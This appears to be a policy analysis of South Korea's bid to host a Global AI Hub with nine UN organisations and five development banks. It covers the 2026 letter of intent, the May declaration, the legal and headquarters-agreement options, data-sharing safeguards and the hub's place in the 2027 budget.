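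A month earlier, on September 9, Koo had signed a letter of intent with the African Development Bank for a separate Korea-Africa AI hub, also expected to be in South Korea. According to the bank's press release on allAfrica, *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026), South Korean public and private institutions will fund the hub. The agreement supports adding AI to projects the bank already finances. The partners plan to review progress over two years and may then widen the hub's mandate.

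The African Development Bank was not one of the five banks in May, and the release does not connect the new hub with the Global AI Hub. The new hub may become part of what Koo proposed or remain a regional programme with a similar name.

The bank's existing fund with South Korea shows how such a link could work. About $50 million from the fund went to technical assistance and project preparation, and the bank credits this money with helping to finance more than 40 operations worth over $6 billion in total. Some of those projects would surely have gone ahead without the grants, so the whole $6 billion can't be attributed to them. But preparation costs little compared with construction, and a technical hub could plausibly do it well.

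### The comparison with Rome

UNDP's AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome is the nearest existing model. Italy's industry ministry and UNDP launched it in 2025 and lead it jointly, with the G7's endorsement. According to UNDP, it connects companies from G7 countries with African companies and has its own money to invest alongside partners in Africa.

One of its partners is DeepLeaf, a Moroccan start-up that uses AI to monitor crop health. DeepLeaf opened its underlying model so that founders elsewhere in Africa could build tools for their own crops. UNDP says the model now reaches millions of farmers, though it is reporting on its own programme. South Korea hopes for this kind of reuse, which happened here without nine organisations having to agree on a platform.

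| Initiative | Main partners | Main work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Hub | South Korea, nine international organisations, five development banks | Standards, sharing of data and models, joint tools | Not yet open |
| Korea-WBG Global Digital Knowledge Center | South Korea, World Bank | Advice, research and training for governments | Open since December 2025 |
| Korea-Africa AI hub | South Korea, African Development Bank | AI in development projects in Africa | Letter of intent signed |
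| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Italy, UNDP | Company partnerships and investment in Africa | Launched in 2025 |

The Rome hub starts with a company's existing product and looks for ways to spread it, while South Korea plans to build a platform first and find uses for it later. The Italian approach can produce results sooner. South Korea's could do more in the long run because it would let the WHO and the WFP use each other's data, which a partnership between companies does not, but more can go wrong before it helps anyone.

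### Whether the hub would duplicate existing UN work

The UN already has an AI hub that does much of what is planned for the first stage. The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides digital services to UN bodies, announced it in June 2025. UNICC's *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025) describes the hub's services as advice, shared software, tools made for particular organisations, and training for UN staff. UNICC also runs a "sandbox", a secure environment where agencies can test AI systems. According to UNICC's *AI Sandbox as a Service*, agencies can reuse datasets and trained models there to reduce duplicated effort.

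In December 2025 a UN working group added an online directory, the UN AI Resource Hub. It lists more than 750 AI initiatives from over 50 UN entities, according to the ITU. UNDP and the ITU, which both signed South Korea's letter of intent, helped build it. Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* describes another UN portal, which maps work on digital cooperation to find gaps and overlaps.

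Supporters of the hub can reasonably reply that a directory helps people find projects but does not build them. UNICC mainly serves international organisations, so a health ministry in a poor country would still need someone to adapt a tool for its clinics and pay for the work. South Korea is offering a connection to companies and development banks, which UNICC's hub was not designed to provide.

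The Gwangju Institute proposed dealing with the overlap by attracting UNICC's Asia-Pacific hub to the city as part of its bid. This seems the most sensible approach, because the agencies could keep their existing sandbox and South Korea could add computing power and engineers to it. If the government builds a new platform instead, the objection is hard to answer. The case for the second stage is stronger, since there is plenty of room for more projects in the field.

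### Whether the agencies could share their data

How much the agencies can share depends on the data. Public statistics are easy to share, and the agencies are already pooling them without South Korea's help. In September 2026 the UN opened the UN System Data Commons, a platform built on Google's open-source software that lets people and AI systems search statistics from many agencies. *ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that 26 UN organisations have committed to using it. The UN plans to move 80% of its statistical datasets to the platform by 2027.

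UNICEF had tested the need for this by asking six AI models questions about global development and collecting more than 133,000 answers. The average accuracy was 21.2%, partly because about three in five answers contained no usable number. Newer models have since overtaken most of the six.

Records about individual people are far more difficult. UNHCR (2025) says it is developing an online service where displaced people can register for help such as cash assistance and make appointments with the aid of an AI assistant. Someone who obtained such records could find people hiding from a government or an armed group. Health records carry similar risks, for example for people with HIV in countries where they face discrimination. Data-protection rules also usually restrict the use of this information for purposes other than the one people gave it for.

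Russell said a credible hub needs strong governance, sustainable financing and safeguards that are in place from the start. She named privacy violations, bias and misuse as real risks for children.

An official from Cha Ji-ho's office told Asia Business Daily that the organisations saw South Korea as a place where they could share data safely without depending on the United States or China. This reasoning has some basis, since the Data Commons runs on Google's software and UNICC's technical partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But South Korea is only partly independent, because its data centers also rely heavily on American chips.

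The reply also leaves out the host. The LG CNS program is for refugees who are suing the South Korean authorities, and it reads their asylum files. If a hub funded by the South Korean government stored such files, the government might be able to see the files of people suing it. An agency would need a legal guarantee that the host could not look at its data, and technical safeguards to prevent it.

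Agencies can often cooperate without exchanging personal records. UNHCR could train a model on its own computers and share only the finished model. Several agencies could also train one together through federated learning, in which each keeps its records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. With either method, a model can sometimes reveal parts of the data it learned from, so the agencies would have to test it for leaks before sharing it. Many useful projects need no names at all. The nutrition map described above, for example, could use district averages.

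Even shared data may not be good enough. UNHCR warns that gaps in data, bias, sudden shocks and weak digital infrastructure can make AI models less reliable. Sharing would fill some of the gaps, but it would do little for places where nobody has been able to carry out a survey, which are often where the WFP and UNHCR most need a forecast.

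## How South Korea sought the support of UN agencies

Kim Min-seok left Seoul on March 12, 2026, two days after the task force first met, for a week of talks in Washington, New York and Geneva. He needed UN agencies to endorse the hub. According to Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026), a news agency report in an Indian newspaper, he planned to discuss the hub with UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the heads of UNICEF and UNDP in New York, and to visit the WHO, the ILO and the IOM in Geneva.

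### Washington and New York

The Washington stop was mostly about other business. On the day Kim left, the National Assembly passed a law to carry out South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. Vice President JD Vance welcomed the law when he met Kim at the White House a few hours later, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Vance welcomes Nat'l Assembly passage of U.S. investment bill* (2026).

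The next day Kim spoke with President Trump for about 20 minutes. According to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Min-seok* (2026), he told Korean correspondents that Trump had spent much of the time asking for his views on North Korea. Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim* (2026) describes the meeting as unscheduled, so Kim is unlikely to have gone in with a prepared case for the hub.

People familiar with the negotiations later told Asia Business Daily that senior White House officials, Guterres and the Swiss president had all called South Korea's plan innovative. No American, UN or Swiss statement confirming this has come to light. They could also have said it out of politeness, without agreeing to any of the proposal.

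Guterres could do little more than encourage the agencies, since he cannot direct most of them and his term ends on December 31, 2026, before the hub is due to open. The visits to UNDP and UNICEF were more useful. UNDP signed the letter of intent within days. UNICEF did not sign in Geneva, but it had signed its own letter by the time its head, Catherine Russell, came to Seoul in late April, according to UNICEF (2026).

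UNICEF calls the hub "a Korean Government initiative" that it has agreed to support, which leaves Seoul responsible for the project. Russell welcomed South Korea's leadership and agreed with Kim to proceed in phases. They also discussed climate programmes for more than a million children and humanitarian work on two continents and in the Middle East. During the visit, the hosts celebrated EuBiologics, a South Korean supplier that has won more than 100 billion won in UNICEF contracts. Park reported that Russell praised South Korea for rising from aid recipient to sixth-largest donor.

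UNICEF's signature is weak evidence of how much it would contribute, because an agency with so many ties to a donor has good reason to sign a letter that requires nothing of it. Russell's wish to have UNICEF staff at the hub is better evidence, because posting people to South Korea would take some of them away from other work.

### The letter of intent

In Geneva, Kim met separately with Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Amy Pope of the IOM and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of the WHO. Diplomacy Beyond reported that, according to the prime minister's office, all three supported the plan and agreed to stay in close contact about the details. This is the South Korean account, but the three agencies' signatures also indicate that they supported the plan.

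The ILO, the IOM, the ITU, the WHO, the WFP and UNDP signed the letter of intent with the Ministry of Science and ICT on March 17. Some press reports suggest March 18 because the prime minister's office announced the signing that day. Gokce (2026) reported the announcement for the Turkish news agency Anadolu in *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with 6 UN Agencies*. The dates don't conflict, because Seoul is eight hours ahead of Geneva in March, and a ceremony late on a Tuesday afternoon in Geneva takes place on Wednesday in Seoul.

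The government and the agencies do not appear to have published the letter. According to Diplomacy Beyond, it records each agency's willingness to engage further, and leaves the hub's governance, structure and funding to later negotiations. That commits the two sides to very little:

- The agencies said they were willing to work with South Korea on setting up a hub there. They did not promise staff, data or money.
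- South Korea said it was willing to do the same. It did not promise a building or a sum.

Breeze in Busan lists questions that a letter of this kind leaves open, including the hub's legal status, its staff's immunities, who pays, and how far the host can interfere in its administration. Any of the seven signatories could withdraw without breaking a legal obligation. A withdrawal would mainly embarrass South Korea, whose prime minister flew to Geneva for the ceremony.

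South Korea could collect six signatures at once because it asked only for non-binding letters. The head of an agency can usually sign such a letter without asking the member states, whereas a promise of posts or money may have to go through a governing body that meets only a few times a year.

The task force first met on March 10, and the agencies signed the joint text on March 17. Six organisations rarely clear such a text in a week, so negotiators must have settled most of the wording before the task force existed. The ITU and the WFP both signed, although neither was on Kim's published itinerary, so others had presumably persuaded them, most likely Cha Ji-ho, the foreign ministry or the science ministry. Kim's trip probably confirmed at a senior level what officials had already arranged.

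Breeze in Busan saw the range of agencies as the letter's main strength. It argued that a letter with one technical agency might have looked like another country seeking prestige from AI, while this group pointed to practical work in health, labour, food and migration. But the range will also slow the next stage, because a binding arrangement has to satisfy six legal departments with different rules on staff, data and procurement.

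### The call with the Swiss president

The day after the signing, Kim and Swiss President Guy Parmelin spoke by phone for 20 minutes at Parmelin's request. Kim said South Korea hoped to contribute as a country strong in information technology, and asked Switzerland to take an interest in the hub. Parmelin said he wanted closer ties between the two countries and further discussion of the hub, according to Diplomacy Beyond.

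Switzerland had reason to call because four of the six agencies that had just signed have their headquarters in Geneva, which gains money and influence from hosting such organisations. Parmelin may well have wanted to know whether South Korea hoped to move jobs out of Switzerland.

Kim answered by describing the hub as a programme for discussion, which sounds much smaller than Kim Woo-chang's proposal to gather all international organisations' AI functions in South Korea. He may have chosen the smaller description because his listener was Swiss. It may also have been more honest, since none of the six agencies had agreed to move anything.

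Parmelin neither endorsed the hub nor objected to it. Swiss opposition could be an obstacle, because Switzerland is a member of the agencies as well as their host and can raise the hub when the agencies discuss budgets and offices.

### The declaration of May 21

Kim Min-seok and the ministries involved held the ceremony for the Global AI Hub at the Grand Hyatt hotel in Seoul. UNICEF, UNHCR and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) joined the six organisations that had signed in March. Five development banks also took part. The table shows how each of the nine organisations came to join the declaration.

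| Organisation | Headquarters | On Kim's March itinerary | Signed the letter of March 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Geneva | Yes | Yes |
| IOM | Geneva | Yes | Yes |
| WHO | Geneva | Yes | Yes |
| ITU | Geneva | No | Yes |
| UNDP | New York | Yes | Yes |
| WFP | Rome | No | Yes |
| UNICEF | New York | Yes | No, but signed its own letter by late April |
| UNHCR | Geneva | No | No |
| UNEP | Nairobi | No | No |

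The participants issued a joint statement under the slogan "AI for all, AI to solve global challenges". Digital Today reports that the statement set out the hub's three roles, and that the government, the organisations and the banks planned to write a phased implementation plan through working groups and keep permanent channels of communication open. In its summary of the statement, Digital Today mentions no deadline for the plan, number of staff or contribution from any participant.

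The statement still went further than the March letter. It gave the partners a shared description of the hub and a procedure for working out the rest. It also brought in the development banks, which could eventually help pay for projects. But it set out a vision and did not create an organisation.

Four agency heads came to Seoul and spoke: Pope, Houngbo, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU and Alexander De Croo of UNDP. (The English version of Digital Today's article wrongly names De Croo's predecessor, Achim Steiner.) They promised to commit their organisations' full capabilities to the hub. Such promises are common in congratulatory speeches, but the agency heads' trip to Seoul suggests real interest in the project.

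The hub was still a proposal in May, with no office, staff or budget, but some guests treated it as if it already existed. The ITU called the event the "launch" of the hub, and Bogdan-Martin said that initiatives like it were "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere". The day after the ceremony, Houngbo congratulated President Lee on the launch, according to The Asia Business Daily. However, the newspaper's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era* (2026) reported that on the day of the ceremony he had thanked the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, for South Korea's proposal for a global AI initiative.

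Houngbo's later remarks were also more careful. At the ILO's annual conference in Geneva in June, he said he hoped cooperation would deepen through South Korea's effort to build the hub and through joint projects, according to Herald Business' *Meeting held on sidelines of 114th ILO Conference in Geneva*. Of the nine organisations, the ILO has probably said the most in public about the hub. Its head has repeatedly backed the idea without announcing what the ILO would contribute.

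### From agency heads to governments

Until May, South Korea had mainly approached the heads of the agencies. In mid-July, its science, finance and foreign ministries turned to the agencies' member governments by briefing diplomats posted to Seoul. 이 reported that the ministries wanted to explain the hub to the international community directly.

The briefing was sensible, though arguably late. Member states can ask why the ILO or the WHO is sending staff to a new office while cutting posts elsewhere, so South Korea needs them at least to tolerate the plan. Diplomats from some 60 countries attended, though attendance does not imply support, and UN agencies typically have more than 150 member states.

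President Lee addressed a larger audience at the General Assembly on September 22, but the hub was a secondary subject of his speech. His main proposal, according to 최, was a coalition of "constructive contributor" countries to protect energy supplies and the safe passage of ships through international straits. Lee presented the hub as part of a "global AI basic society", an international version of his domestic programme.

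South Korea sought support for the hub much as Lee proposed building the coalition. He said the most realistic method was for countries able and willing to supply global public goods to start working together, and to widen the cooperation gradually while respecting the UN's functions. South Korea found six willing agencies, added three more and the banks, and only then explained the plan to most other governments.

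This approach avoids a long negotiation among all UN members, but it gives the hub a weaker mandate. On March 10, the prime minister's office had mentioned discussions about establishing the platform within the UN, according to MLex. By October, Science Minister Bae Gyeong-hun was calling it a joint platform of the South Korean government and international organisations. A joint platform does not need a General Assembly vote, but it cannot claim to speak for the UN.

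Bae said on October 19, at the World Bank's summit in Seoul, that the hub would launch soon. 박, reporting for ZDNet Korea, counted nine organisations and five banks as participants, the same numbers as in May. Bae co-chaired the meeting with the World Bank's Sangbu Kim, which suggests that the bank was comfortable with the announcement.

The meaning of "soon" is unclear. In late May, officials were aiming for 2027, and in October the government had not yet invited cities to apply to host the hub. If Bae was right, the first version of the hub will probably be modest, because a small secretariat could start work in borrowed offices within months but a campus with resident staff from nine organisations could not.

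### The reported contest among seven countries

In late May, Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea had beaten the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India to the hub. A senior South Korean official said that other countries had offered "far more" in contributions. According to the article, South Korea was also at a disadvantage because American and European staff preferred to work in Western countries, but it won because of the quality of its plan.

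All of this comes from the presidential office, the government and the Democratic Party. The article does not give the size of any offer, including South Korea's, or the name of the agency that received them. No confirmation from the other six governments or a UN agency has been found.

The hub's origin also casts doubt on the account. The news agency report in Lokmat Times described the hub in March as newly proposed by the South Korean government. Countries compete to host a body when an organisation decides to create one and invites offers, as happened with the Green Climate Fund. Here South Korea came up with the project itself and looked for partners, so it is difficult to see how six other countries could have bid for it, at least under that name.

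The United States is the least likely of the supposed rivals. Asia Business Daily says that Washington had suspended funding to the UN, and the United States formally left the WHO in January 2026. A government cutting its payments to UN agencies is unlikely to have offered them a huge sum for a new AI platform. The paper also reports that White House officials and the Swiss president praised South Korea's plan, which they would be unlikely to do if their countries were competing with it.

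In a more plausible version of the story, South Korean negotiators heard from an agency that another government was offering money for an AI office or programme, and counted that government as a rival. Several countries want to host international work on AI, and some may have made offers to individual agencies. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, and Switzerland wants Geneva to keep its central role.

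Italy is missing from the list, although it is the one country that demonstrably has a UN-linked AI hub. It launched the hub in Rome with UNDP in 2025, and UNDP later signed South Korea's letter as well. An agency can evidently have AI partnerships with several host countries at once. If so, no country's success, including South Korea's, shuts out the others.

Officials also had an interest in describing the outcome as a victory over richer bidders, because that makes the negotiators look skilful and the hub look valuable. It also suggests that South Korea got a bargain, which helps when the government asks the National Assembly for money. The claim about staff preferences is easier to believe because it doesn't make the officials look good. Those preferences will also come up again when the agencies ask people in Geneva or New York to move.

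### Whether a US ally can be neutral ground

South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, hosts American troops and is a major producer of memory chips for AI. An international AI platform there could look like part of an American network, especially to China and to countries that do not want to choose between the two. Breeze in Busan raises this objection, saying that South Korea "is not Switzerland" and would sound disingenuous if it claimed to stand outside the rivalry.

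On his March trip, Kim discussed a $350 billion investment with the American vice president, North Korea with the American president, and a shared platform with the UN. Combining these subjects was not improper, since prime ministers do so when they travel. But a Chinese or Iranian diplomat could reasonably wonder how South Korea would respond if Washington asked it to keep certain countries out of the hub's projects.

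Breeze in Busan replies that a host must be predictable, competent and careful to keep its short-term interests from influencing the institution's work, but does not have to be neutral. UN history supports this. The UN has its headquarters in New York, the WFP is in Rome and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, is in Paris, all in NATO countries. The Green Climate Fund has been based in South Korea for more than a decade.

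A host government can obstruct an organisation by refusing visas. In 2025, the United States refused them to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the General Assembly in New York. The Assembly let Abbas speak by video, but a small new hub would be less able to work around such refusals.

An official in Cha Ji-ho's office answered differently, saying that South Korea had won recognition as a safe place to share data, independent of the United States and China. This is close to the claim of neutrality that Breeze in Busan warned against. It is also doubtful that the hub's computing would be independent, because the United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips and could in principle set conditions on who uses them.

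South Korea has some evidence that other countries trust it on AI. Both the United States and China accepted the AI initiative at the APEC summit it hosted in 2025. In October 2026, The Korea Herald reported that South Korea's UN ambassador had been appointed co-chair of the dialogue on AI governance, which also suggests trust. Chairing talks is less sensitive than storing data, but the role calls for someone governments expect to be fair.

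North Korea may be the hardest case, and it tends to be left out of the debate over the American alliance. The two Koreas have never signed a peace treaty. The WFP, the WHO and UNICEF have all run programmes in the North, and a model that estimated hunger there by district would interest South Korean intelligence as much as aid workers. So North Korea would have good reason to refuse data to any agency that might process it in the South. The agencies could keep such work in Rome or Geneva, but that would leave one of the region's poorest countries out of the hub's projects.

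The objection is manageable for most of the planned work. A tool that helps a clinic in Kenya is not suspect just because engineers built it in South Korea. The agencies would need firm rules that let them choose which countries they help and which staff they send, whatever the host government or its ally prefers.

### Whether South Korea has won the bid

In March, Breeze in Busan wrote that South Korea "has not yet secured a UN AI institution". In late May, six days after the declaration, Asia Business Daily treated the matter as settled. The declaration could in principle reflect real progress between the two articles.

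The disagreement over whether the bid had succeeded mostly reflects different standards. Breeze in Busan pointed out in March that there was no headquarters agreement, no host city and no public plan for what the agencies would bring. The declaration supplied none of these. Asia Business Daily's own article says the government was still choosing a city and negotiating the number of staff.

The same article cites the speed of the talks as a sign of success. It says UN negotiations usually take years just to review the articles of an agreement, while this deal took a few months, and that a senior UN official told Cha's team he or she had never seen the UN sign anything so fast. The comparison is unfair, since agreements take years because lawyers argue over binding clauses. South Korea had signed a letter and a statement without binding clauses, and it still has to negotiate those clauses.

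Later statements are closer to Breeze in Busan's view. In June, the labour minister told the ILO conference that South Korea "will establish" the hub with international organisations and development banks, according to SBS Star. On June 30, 박 reported that site selection was only beginning. A week later, Kim Dong-hwan still discussed South Korea's chances of winning the hub in an ETNews column, and said the country was actively working to attract and build it. In October, Bae also described the launch as still to come. In late November, 김 described the hub as something the government wanted to create.

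Asia Business Daily was right that South Korea had won, if winning means becoming the agencies' chosen partner for a hub that South Korea itself proposed. The government had done that by May 21. Nine organisations have publicly agreed to develop the project with South Korea, and there is no sign that they are considering another country for it.

Winning the agencies' AI functions, as Kim Woo-chang originally proposed, would be a much larger achievement, and there is little evidence that South Korea has done so. Breeze in Busan wrote that the bid might end in something smaller, such as a training centre, a regional office or several functions spread over different sites, which still seems the most likely result. UNICEF has asked to have staff at the hub, but that is much less than moving its AI work there, and none of the nine organisations is known to have approved a permanent post in South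 Korea.

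## The legal agreement and money needed to host the hub

The letter of intent of March 2026 left nearly everything that makes an office work to later talks. A project like this usually becomes a working office in roughly this order:

1. The partners choose a legal form. The hub could be a new organisation, a set of branch offices, or a programme that one agency runs for the others.
2. The head of each organisation asks its governing body to approve whatever exceeds the head's own powers, such as new permanent posts.
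3. South Korea and the organisation, or organisations, negotiate and sign a headquarters agreement.
4. South Korea ratifies the agreement. The constitution requires the National Assembly's consent to treaties that impose a major financial burden or deal with matters reserved for statute, such as tax.
5. The partners sign funding agreements, which fix the amounts, the period and the auditing.
6. The host hands over the premises, and the organisations transfer or recruit staff.

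Some of these steps can overlap, and an agreement that only applies treaties South Korea has already ratified might not need a vote in the Assembly. But the legal form has to be decided early because it determines who signs everything else.

### What a headquarters agreement settles

South Korea already owes most of the nine organisations some legal protection, because it has joined the two main treaties on UN immunities. The 1946 treaty covers the UN and programmes such as UNDP and UNICEF, while the 1947 treaty covers specialised agencies such as the ILO, the WHO and the ITU. Neither treaty covers the IOM, which relies on agreements with individual states. The five development banks have immunities under their charters, and South Korea is a shareholder in all five.

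A headquarters agreement applies these general rules to a particular office and covers what they leave out. It starts with legal personality, which lets an organisation sign contracts, own property and hire people in its own name. Without it, an agency or a Korean foundation would have to sign the hub's lease and employ its engineers.

Immunity from legal action means Korean courts cannot hear a case against the organisation unless it agrees. The organisation normally has to offer another way to settle disputes, such as arbitration with its suppliers. Ordinary staff have immunity only for what they do in their jobs, so an engineer who causes a car crash while off duty could still be taken to court.

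Staff usually pay no income tax on their salaries, and the organisation pays no customs duty on official equipment. The customs exemption would be worth more to an AI hub than to most offices, because servers are expensive. It would not exempt the hub from American export controls on the servers' chips.

The host also promises visas for staff, their families and official visitors, whatever their nationality. Police may enter the premises only with the organisation's consent, although Korean law otherwise applies inside the building.

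The data provisions need the most new drafting. The 1946 treaty protects the UN's archives "wherever located", which helps when files are on a server outside the premises, but it was written with paper records in mind. The hub might rent computing from a Korean company or use a state data center. The agreement should say that an agency's data and trained models on those machines remain the agency's, that Korean search warrants do not apply to them, and that the operator must pass any request for them to the agency.

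Breeze in Busan recommended in March that the government use the Green Climate Fund's headquarters agreement as a template and start drafting its own before anyone asked for one. That is good advice for immunities, tax and visas, but it helps less with data, because the Fund was set up to finance climate projects, not to process other organisations' records on refugees or patients.

### One organisation, several offices or a shared programme

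A single organisation can sign one agreement and apply one set of staff rules. The hub's partners have nine sets of rules, before counting the banks. Each of the possible legal forms deals with this differently:

| Legal form | Who has to agree | Whose rules apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new organisation | Its founding governments, by treaty, or an existing international body, by resolution | Its own | Slow to create, and without immunities in other countries at first |
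| Branch offices on one site | South Korea and each agency separately | Each agency's own | Nobody can direct the joint work |
| A programme run by one agency | The lead agency, then the others through agreements with it | Mostly the lead agency's | The other agencies depend on the lead agency |

A new organisation would suit the shared platform best, because a single body could hire the specialists and control access to the data. But governments would have to found it, and its immunities would apply only in South Korea unless other states granted their own. The Green Climate Fund, which is not a UN agency, has for years had to negotiate immunities separately with each country where it works.

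South Korea has turned one of its own projects into an international organisation before. The Global Green Growth Institute, which advises governments on environmentally sustainable growth, began in Seoul in 2010 as a foundation under Korean law. It became an international organisation in October 2012, when a treaty among its founding members took effect. The hub could start the same way, but as a Korean foundation it would have no immunity until a treaty took effect, so the agencies would have good reason to keep sensitive records away from it.

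Branch offices are the easiest form to set up legally. UNHCR, the IOM and UNDP already have offices in South Korea, and an agency with an office there could add a few AI staff without founding a new body. But nine offices in one building could still run separate programmes, which the hub is supposed to change.

In the remaining form, one agency employs the core team and signs the contracts, while the others lend staff or join particular projects. UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV, has worked similarly since 1996, with several UN organisations as co-sponsors and the WHO providing the administration. UNDP would be an obvious candidate to lead the hub, because it already manages pooled funds for other UN bodies and runs the AI hub in Rome with Italy, but the ITU has more technical authority. This form looks like the best compromise for the hub's first years, though the WHO or UNHCR might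 not want another agency's rules to govern their records.

### The Green Climate Fund as a precedent

The Green Climate Fund is an example of how long the legal work takes when most of the hard questions are already settled. Governments approved the Fund's founding document at the UN climate conference in Durban in December 2011 and invited countries to bid to host the Fund. South Korea competed with Germany, Mexico, Namibia, Poland and Switzerland.

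| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 20, 2012 | The Fund's board chooses Songdo |
| December 2012 | The UN climate conference in Doha endorses the choice |
| June 10, 2013 | South Korea and the Fund sign the headquarters agreement |
| August 2013 | The agreement takes effect |
| December 4, 2013 | The headquarters opens |
| November 2015 | The board approves the first projects |

The agreement came less than eight months after the board's choice, and the opening followed less than six months later. The Fund then took almost two years to approve its first project, partly because it still had to raise money and write its procedures. The AI hub could likewise hold an opening ceremony long before it does any useful work.

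South Korea promised the Fund rent-free offices, $1 million a year towards running costs until 2019, and $40 million over several years to help developing countries prepare for the Fund's programmes. The cash pledges total less than $50 million.

South Korea pledged far more to the Fund as a donor than as a host. It offered $100 million in the first fundraising round, in 2014, then $200 million in the second and $300 million in the third. This money is for climate projects abroad and was not a condition of hosting, but it is awkward for a country to give little to an organization it hosts. If the same happens with the AI hub, the contribution officials are discussing now could be a small part of what South Korea eventually spends.

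The hub looks harder to set up than the Fund in most respects. When South Korea was chosen to host the Fund, it had to provide a home for an organization that already had a board, a founding document and a mandate from nearly every government. Other countries were expected to pay for most of the Fund's work. South Korea and the agencies still have to agree on what the AI hub is for and who controls it.

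### The hub in the 2027 budget

In late May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily, officials were discussing how to include the hub's costs in the 2027 budget. The hub appeared in the science ministry's proposal, which the cabinet approved on September 1. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, lists the hub under an item called "AI inclusive society", worth 1.1707 trillion won. The item also pays for university AI programmes and new graduate schools, and the published breakdowns give no separate amount for the hub.

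A rough estimate is still possible from the figures in 장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*. The item grows by 196.3 billion won, from 974.4 billion in 2026. Six programmes that appear to belong to it account for about 185.9 billion won of that growth:

| Programme | Increase in 2027 (billion won) |
|---|---|
| Training in combining AI with other fields | 72.6 |
| AI-centred universities | 67.0 |
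| Top early-career AI researchers | 20.0 |
| Digital services for villages | 17.7 |
| Public AI competition | 6.0 |
| Development of AI services for the public | 2.6 |

That leaves about 10 billion won of growth, or several million dollars, for the hub, the graduate schools and everything else in the item. The hub could get more if the ministry has cut other programmes. Even so, the figures fit a secretariat and a few trial projects much better than a large campus.

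The National Assembly passed the budget on December 2. It gave the science ministry 29.729 trillion won, 81.5 billion more than the government had requested (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The ministry's AI spending stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, 김 (2026) reported the next day in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*. The hub therefore probably kept its funding, although a change to such a small programme might not show in a total rounded to the nearest 100 billion won.

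Other ministries may help the science ministry pay for the hub. The science ministry has 57% of the government's AI budget, as 서 notes, and other ministries have the rest. The foreign ministry pays many of South Korea's contributions to UN bodies, and the finance ministry deals with the development banks, so either could pay part of the cost.

Computing is funded from another part of the budget. The ministry plans to spend 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, mainly so that South Korea can develop its own leading AI model. Demand for the state's chips is already strong, and UN agencies would add to it. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should publish its rules for allocating the chips early and reserve some for small companies and university laboratories.

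It is also unclear what South Korea offered the agencies. Officials told Asia Business Daily only that the proposed contribution was relatively small. In the same article, an official from Cha Ji-ho's office said the agencies had rated South Korea highly for its financial capacity. If so, the agencies may expect South Korea to pay more later.

Office space is a minor part of hosting, as Breeze in Busan points out. An international office also needs translators, lawyers, information security and programme funding every year. In March, the outlet asked which ministry would pay for what, whether local governments would share the cost, and whether the hub would have to compete for funding every year. The 2027 budget only partly shows which ministry will pay for what, and it covers only one year.

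### Who would pay the staff, and how many would be Korean

The government and the UN were discussing staff numbers and the Korean share in late May. Neither side is known to have announced a result since.

The agencies are unlikely to pay for many posts from their own budgets in 2027. The ILO, the WHO and the ITU budget for two years at a time, and their current budgets run to the end of 2027. The agencies' heads can move some existing posts, but new ones paid for by all member states would normally have to wait for the next budgets. Until then, South Korea or another donor would have to pay for most additional staff.

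South Korea could fund the hub's staff through a voluntary contribution to a UN agency, which would then hire people under its own rules. UN bodies usually keep about 7% to 13% of such contributions for administration, so South Korea would pay more than the cost of the salaries. It could also lend the hub civil servants or engineers and continue to pay them itself. That would be cheaper and quicker, but agencies limit how far lent staff can manage UN money or see confidential records.

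Hiring a high proportion of Korean staff would create skilled jobs for Koreans, give Korean engineers experience of UN work, and provide the hub with people who could deal with local ministries. However, the UN Charter makes competence and integrity the main test for hiring, calls for staff from as many countries as possible, and forbids staff to take instructions from any government. The specialised agencies have similar rules, and a fixed Korean quota for international posts would be difficult to defend under such rules.

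The two sides could more easily reach a high share of Korean staff without a quota, because UN offices normally recruit their administrative and support staff locally. The more sensitive posts are those of the director, the people who choose projects, and the engineers with access to the agencies' data. If South Korea pays for the hub and Koreans hold most of those posts, other governments will see the hub as a Korean institution with UN partners.

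Military service is a smaller complication. The 1946 treaty exempts UN officials from it, but South Korea did not accept that clause for its own nationals. Young Korean men working at the hub would still have to serve unless the government made a separate arrangement, and many AI engineers are that age.

### How the UN's shortage of money affects the bid

The shortage is probably one of the main reasons the agencies listened to South Korea. They have faced deep cuts since the United States suspended funding. In May 2025 the WHO's member states approved a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than first planned. The following month UNHCR announced it would cut about 3,500 posts. Agencies facing such cuts cannot easily hire their own AI teams, so an offer of engineers and computing from a rich host is attractive.

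UN80, the reform programme that Guterres began in 2025, also encourages agencies to move posts from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities such as Nairobi. South Korea can use this policy to argue against Geneva, but not against Nairobi, where salaries and rents are lower and several agencies already have large offices.

But if the agencies are too short of money to pay for staff or programmes, South Korea will have to finance most of the hub, and its influence will grow with its share of the funding. The agencies would then find it harder to refuse a Korean supplier or a project that South Korea wanted. The hub would also depend on one country's annual budget. If a future government lost interest, no other donor would be obliged to step in.

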